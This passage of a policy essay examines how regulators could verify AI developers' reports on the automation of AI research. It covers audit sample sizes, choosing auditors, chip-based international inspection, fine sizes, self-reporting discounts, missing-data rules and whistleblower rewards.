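0.95 × 53% + 5% ≈ 55%

With a sample of 400, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 60%. The whole interval is above 50%, which confirms that the trigger was met.

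The developer now has a reason to find the missing logs. If it does, and they look like the rest, the estimate falls to 53%, with an interval of 48% to 58%. That no longer settles the matter. The sample needed for 95% confidence near a 50% threshold is roughly

n = 0.96 ÷ d²

where d is the distance between the estimate and the threshold. For a distance of three percentage points, the auditor needs about 1,070 chip-hours. If each takes two hours to check, this is more than a year's work for one person. For a distance of one point, the number rises to 9,600.

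The rule therefore has to specify what happens while the result is uncertain. It could adopt the banks' yellow zone and impose lighter obligations until the developer shows that it is below the threshold. The obligations that follow a confirmed crossing should also match what the indicator measures. Crossing this threshold would show that AI directs most experiments but not that discoveries are arriving twice as fast, so it would justify an outside assessment of the pace of research.

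### Who should do the checking

A government body can compel a company to hand over records and doesn't need the company's fees. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, recommends that governments consider requiring standard reports on the automation of AI research. It also suggests that governments could place auditors or supervisors inside companies, and compares this to the agencies that oversee US nuclear plants and national banks. The bank supervisor is a mixed precedent, since it apparently didn't follow up on warning signs about JPMorgan's trades.

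Governments can also pressure their own inspectors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to report to it informally. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A government that wanted to speed up its country's companies, or slow one it disliked, could influence the measurements. Publishing the methods and giving the body's leaders fixed terms would make this harder, and a second measurement by someone outside government would help reveal it.

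Accredited private auditors could provide that second measurement. Their main weakness is that the audited company usually pays them. In September, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

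If developers paid into a common fund and a public body assigned auditors at random, as researchers did in Gujarat, an auditor couldn't lose work by reporting a high figure. There is enough money for such a fund, since Anthropic's planned investment averages $200 million a year, which would cover 40 audits at $5 million each. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that checks the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

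Random assignment works only if there are enough qualified auditors, and many of the best-qualified people work for developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Shared views can bias an auditor, as money can. But excluding these evaluators would remove much of the available expertise, so it would be better to pair them with auditors from other backgrounds and publish any disagreements between them.

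*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have held talks on a standards body that they would help to run and that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Members of the new body could pool funds and expertise, but they would share an interest in lenient definitions.

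Evaluators placed inside a company can watch decisions as they happen and learn what its data mean. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for this work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the Accenture partnership that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Evaluators who work alongside the staff they assess may also come to adopt their outlook. Rotating evaluators regularly and having an outside team recheck a random part of their work would help.

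Companies object that any of these auditors could leak secrets, and thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises and devices, and each can examine only part of its operations. Researchers have also tested secure hardware that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, though so far only on small systems. Many indicators of research automation require job logs and interviews but not a copy of the model's weights, so these audits could expose less than a full safety assessment would.

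Combining several types of auditor would probably be more reliable than using only one. A government body could hold the legal powers and receive the unredacted results, randomly assigned private auditors could take the measurements, and a small embedded team could keep the records complete between audits.

### An international inspectorate

A national system can't check developers in other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulators and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This restriction would address a weakness of the Additional Protocol for nuclear inspections, which gives a state with something to hide little reason to sign.

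Chips are easier to monitor than most AI research because few companies can make them. In the proposal, data centres would report how they use their chips, and auditors could verify the reports by sending coded challenges to randomly selected chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be running an undeclared training job. If a country secretly used 1% of its registered chips for such a job, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. The auditor would learn only whether a chip was in use, not what it was computing. But the method can't find unregistered chips, just as inspectors in Iraq could not find enrichment plants by checking the declared material.

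Belfield assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more compute, and acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the proposal. Automated AI research is meant to produce such improvements. An inspectorate that counted chips could limit how much compute a country devoted to research, but it would need job logs and interviews inside foreign companies to measure how fast that research was advancing. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying an agreement between the United States and China might require their level 4, which they considered infeasible in January 2026.

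## Penalties for misreporting and protection for honest reports

An auditor with good access may catch a false report, but misreporting is still profitable if the penalty times the chance of detection is less than the gain. Suppose a developer saves $100 million by misreporting to delay a trigger for a few months, and has a 20% chance of being caught. To cancel the expected gain, the penalty must be at least 100 ÷ 0.2, or $500 million. The 20% is hypothetical, but detection rates for corporate fraud seem to be low. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are detected. At that rate, the penalty would have to be at least $300 million.

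The table compares the $500 million with the American cap of $1 million for a first violation and the European maximum of 3% of yearly turnover. It treats one euro as equal to one dollar.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 20% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to offset a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap | $200,000 | None is high enough |
| 3% of a $5 billion turnover ($150 million) | $30 million | 67% |
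| 3% of a $20 billion turnover ($600 million) | $120 million | 17% |
| $500 million | $100 million | 20% |

Even if detection were certain, the American fine would take back only 1% of the gain. The European fine rises with turnover, but a larger company usually gains more from a delay too. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is 0.6% of yearly turnover, or about two days' sales. Turnover is also a poor measure of what a young developer gains, because much of the developer's value may lie in a lead over competitors that hasn't yet produced revenue. A fine based on the estimated gain would be more proportionate, though the regulator would have to defend its estimate in court.

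Admati and colleagues add that fines often don't account for the years between offence and payment. If the developer earns 10% a year on the $100 million and pays five years later, the necessary fine rises from $500 million to about $805 million.

### What fines leave out

A developer that lies about a safety threshold may also lose customers and staff. It could lose permission to operate, the threat that finally made Volkswagen explain its emissions. A one-month sales ban would cost a developer with yearly sales of $6 billion $500 million in revenue. Regulators may hesitate to impose a ban that hurts customers who did nothing wrong. They could instead stop the developer from using its newest model for research until an outsider remeasures the indicator. This would hurt few customers and remove much of the gain from the delay.

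Companies routinely promise to cover executives' legal costs and penalties, which makes fining executives less effective. Admati and colleagues cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, which indemnifies its directors and executives as far as Delaware law permits. The law bars indemnification for deliberate fraud, but only after a final court judgment, and few cases reach one.

Admati and colleagues think criminal liability for executives may be the strongest deterrent, because a company can't serve a prison sentence on an executive's behalf. Prosecutors rarely win such cases, partly because responsibility in a large company is hard to trace. Requiring a named executive to sign each report would make it easier to trace. American securities law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts, and knowingly making a false certification is a crime.

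### Why firms often comply when fines are low

*Regulatory Dealing* describes a puzzle named after the economist Winston Harrington. The EPA rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. If only expected fines mattered, most polluters would ignore the rules, but firms comply much of the time.

Harrington's 1988 explanation is that a violation affects how the regulator treats the firm later. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects firms in the first group and fines violators there lightly. A firm caught violating moves to the second group, which faces more inspections and higher fines, and can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

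*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports an experiment in which 114 students faced enforcement with two inspection groups. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars per round. Players in the second group faced a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300 for not complying, so the expected fine was 150, less than the cost of complying. But if an inspector found them complying, they had a 90% chance of returning to the first group, where the expected fine was 10.

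Each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another, so a player in the second group who always violated could expect to lose 1,500 in total, while one who complied there and violated only after returning to the first group could expect to lose about 877. Complying in the second group was therefore the better choice, even though it cost more than the expected fine in any single round. In the experiment, players complied 63% of the time in the second group and 11% in the first, which was lightly inspected. The threat worked, but the difference between the groups was smaller than the theory predicts.

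Escalation appears to matter outside the laboratory too. The EPA gives repeat air polluters higher fines and a "high priority violator" label. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without this escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if fines stayed the same, and that keeping the damage constant would require fines about six times as high.

The puzzle may be smaller than it seems. Heyes points out that true compliance is probably worse than official figures indicate. *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) found that Norwegian data matched the simple theory's prediction: minor violations were common and lightly enforced, while serious ones were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment.

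Fines also deter firms that aren't fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimate that one additional fine for water pollution cuts the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, largely because other firms learn that the regulator is serious about enforcement. They detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. The few leading AI developers would notice if one of them paid a large fine.

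An AI regulator with a low cap on fines could copy the two groups. A developer caught filing a misleading report might have to accept outside measurement every quarter and lose the right to choose its auditor. This would deter a company that expects to file reports for many years, but it would do much less to deter one that thinks a few months of concealment could give it a decisive lead.

### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

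A developer that has already filed a false report needs a reason to correct it. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a party that reports its own violation pays the penalty it could otherwise expect, which is $100 million if the fine is $500 million and the chance of detection is 20%. If the regulator asks for slightly less, the developer does better by confessing. It still loses roughly what it gained from misreporting, so the offer doesn't make misreporting attractive. The obligations that the false report delayed also start sooner.

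The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates. If an employee has already gone to the regulator and the chance of detection has risen to 60%, the fine for confessing should be $300 million. Kaplow and Shavell also explain why some parties stay silent even when the discount is correct on average. Some underestimate the risk, some don't know they have broken a rule, and others have good reason to think nobody will find out.

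Recent American policy is much more generous. In May 2025 the Justice Department promised not to charge companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and repair the damage. A year later, federal prosecutors in Manhattan offered companies that report their own fraud a way to avoid prosecution and fines. According to Admati and colleagues, the offer applies even if senior leaders took part or the press has already exposed the fraud, provided the company makes reasonable efforts to compensate victims. A false research indicator may have no identifiable victims to compensate, so a developer could delay a trigger, keep the gain and confess when discovery seemed close.

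Admati and colleagues show that reducing the fine for companies that confess can increase harm. In their model, a company chooses how much harm to do and when to confess. In one case, the fine takes two-thirds of the profit from misconduct, and the authorities have a 40% chance of detecting it in each period. The expected harm is 7.9 units without a discount, 9.2 with a 50% discount and 11.6 with a 90% discount. The company confesses in the third period, but does more harm before then because it expects a smaller fine. When the fine takes only a sixth of the profit, a 90% discount lowers the harm slightly, from 17.3 to 17.0.

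The two papers are compatible because Kaplow and Shavell's discount leaves the expected penalty for an offence unchanged, while the discounts in the newer model reduce it. An AI regulator should therefore never set the penalty for those who confess below their gain from the delay.

### The incentive not to look

A developer that never measures its research pace has no bad figure to hide. Closer monitoring can further discourage measurement. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) shows this with a bank that wants permission to invest $1 in a risky project. The project is in one of four equally likely states, and nobody knows which unless the bank builds a model.

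| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Expected gain for owners and lenders together | −$0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.60 |
| Expected gain for owners alone | −$0.17 | $0.22 | −$0.08 | $0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in state 4. The owners also want to invest in state 2, because their lenders would bear much of the loss if the project failed.

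The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a rough one that shows only whether it is state 1. If the regulator sees everything, it approves the project only in state 4 when the model is detailed, and the owners expect to gain 0.25 × 0.60, or $0.15. With a rough model, the regulator approves the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project is worth doing on average across those states. The owners then expect to gain 0.25 × (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.60), or $0.185, so the bank builds only the rough model.

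If the regulator instead agrees to look only at the rough model, the bank builds both models and uses the detailed one privately to avoid state 3. This gives the regulator a better result, because the expected gain for owners and lenders together rises from $0.05 to $0.10.

When the bank in the example has less debt, however, its owners bear more of the losses and want the detailed model even if they must share it. Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank's own benefit from information is either very high or very low. If the benefit is very high, the bank will collect the information anyway. If it is very low, the regulator would have to give up so much monitoring to encourage the bank to collect information that the regulator would learn little.

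A developer needs compute logs to run its business, so a regulator can demand them without much risk that the company will stop keeping them. A careful estimate of whether research has doubled in speed is less useful commercially. Anthropic admitted in its private August report that its research might already have doubled in speed, but if such an admission could trigger costly obligations, Anthropic might not include one in its next report.

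The bank example assumes that the regulator can't dictate which model the bank builds. If it could require the detailed model and see the result, it would approve the project only in state 4, for an expected total gain of $0.15, the best outcome of all. This suggests a legal duty for developers to measure a stated indicator by a set method on set dates. Compulsion also does better in Admati and colleagues' model. A compulsory compliance programme that raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60% cuts expected harm from 7.1 to 5.1, but harm rises to 8.7 when the company adopts the same programme voluntarily in return for a 40% discount on fines.

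A set method will become outdated, and a developer's own researchers may know a better one. The law could treat the set method as a minimum and give some protection to any extra analysis. For example, it could let the regulator use a worrying internal estimate as grounds for ordering a new measurement, but not as proof of an offence.

Leitner and Yilmaz suggest that punishing a bank for knowingly making a bad investment can lead it to learn less, since its own models become evidence against it. Punishing every failed project encourages it to learn more but may deter it from good projects. The good-faith exemption in the American AI laws might also cover a developer that never measured anything. To close this gap, the fine for skipping a required measurement should be as large as the fine for falsifying one.

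### Treating missing data as a crossed threshold

Another remedy is to count a value as above the threshold if it is missing, late or impossible to audit. A value is impossible to audit if, for instance, the logs behind it have large gaps or the developer won't show them to the regulator. The EPA uses a similar rule for power plants whose monitors fail too often. A missing report is easier to detect than concealment, so the developer gains nothing by withholding one.

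The rule's drawback is that it causes false alarms. Suppose a regulator expects 200 reports, and the true value is above the threshold in 20 of them. Developers withhold half of these 20, and 5% of the other 180 are missing or unusable because of honest failures. The rule then starts temporary obligations in 19 cases, ten correctly and nine wrongly. If the obligations cost $10 million per case, the false alarms cost $90 million, so the rule is worth having if catching each of the ten hidden crossings is worth more than $9 million.

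Developers would soon learn that withholding data doesn't benefit them. Once the rule had deterred deliberate withholding, nearly all the remaining missing reports would be honest failures, which would make the rule seem unfair. Some developers might falsify data instead of withholding it, so the regulator would still need audits.

A short grace period for a first failure to report would reduce the burden, as would ending the obligations as soon as valid data arrive. The obligations should also be easy to reverse. If a report is missing, a regulator could reasonably require an outside measurement or temporarily limit internal use of the model, but could not reasonably order the model deleted.

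### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

Employees often know about a false report long before an auditor does. If employees who are willing to speak raise the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, the fine needed to offset a $100 million gain falls from $500 million to $250 million.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower whose original information about US securities violations leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The law also bans retaliation and allows anonymous reports through a lawyer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces it, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion.

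Research from before that law suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare and 14% in other industries. In healthcare, people who reveal fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

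Rewards also attract weak claims. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and more than half came from two people. An employee might also wait to report a violation until it has grown, to get a larger reward, although the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

AI laws protect people who report violations but do not reward them. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. But these provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the compute logs and notices that someone has altered them would probably have to rely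 on the state's general whistleblower law. The European Union's general whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act and also protects contractors and job applicants.

Low fines would make a reward system almost useless if it pays whistleblowers a share of the fine. Thirty per cent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which some AI researchers earn in a few months, and a whistleblower may never work in the industry again. The same share of a $500 million fine is $150 million. If legislators kept the low caps on fines, they would have to fund rewards from another source, such as a levy on developers.

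Securities law may already cover some false reports about AI research, because a company that sells shares may describe its research pace to investors, as Anthropic did. If a developer described that pace differently to investors and to a regulator, an employee who could show that the statement to investors was misleading might qualify for an SEC whistleblower award.

### Which errors should go unpunished

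Crossing a threshold shouldn't be an offence. Developers already have a reason to hide a crossing because the obligations that follow cost money, and a fine would give them another. If the obligations cost $100 million and the law adds a $50 million fine for crossing, concealment saves $150 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter concealment would rise from $500 million to $750 million.

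The heavy penalties should apply to how a developer handles the measurement. Offences would include knowingly reporting a false value, altering or destroying logs, skipping a required test, and omitting known reasons to think an estimate is too low. Failing to correct a report after discovering an honest mistake should also be an offence, because it conceals the error.

A developer should face no penalty for reporting a wrong value if it followed the set method, kept its records, stated its uncertainty and corrected the mistake promptly. Estimates of the pace of research depend so much on the method that even a careful developer will sometimes report a value on the wrong side of a threshold. Fining developers for such mistakes would encourage vague reports and wide margins of error.

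The developer should still have to give up what it saved. If an honest mistake delays its obligations by three months and it keeps the $100 million, it gains as much from carelessness as it would from lying. Recovering the money removes that gain without treating the mistake as misconduct.

Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true value. If a developer's errors were equally likely to make its figures too high or too low, the chance of ten in a row making them too low would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. A flawed method could produce such a run without any intent to deceive, so the regulator should investigate before it imposes a fine.
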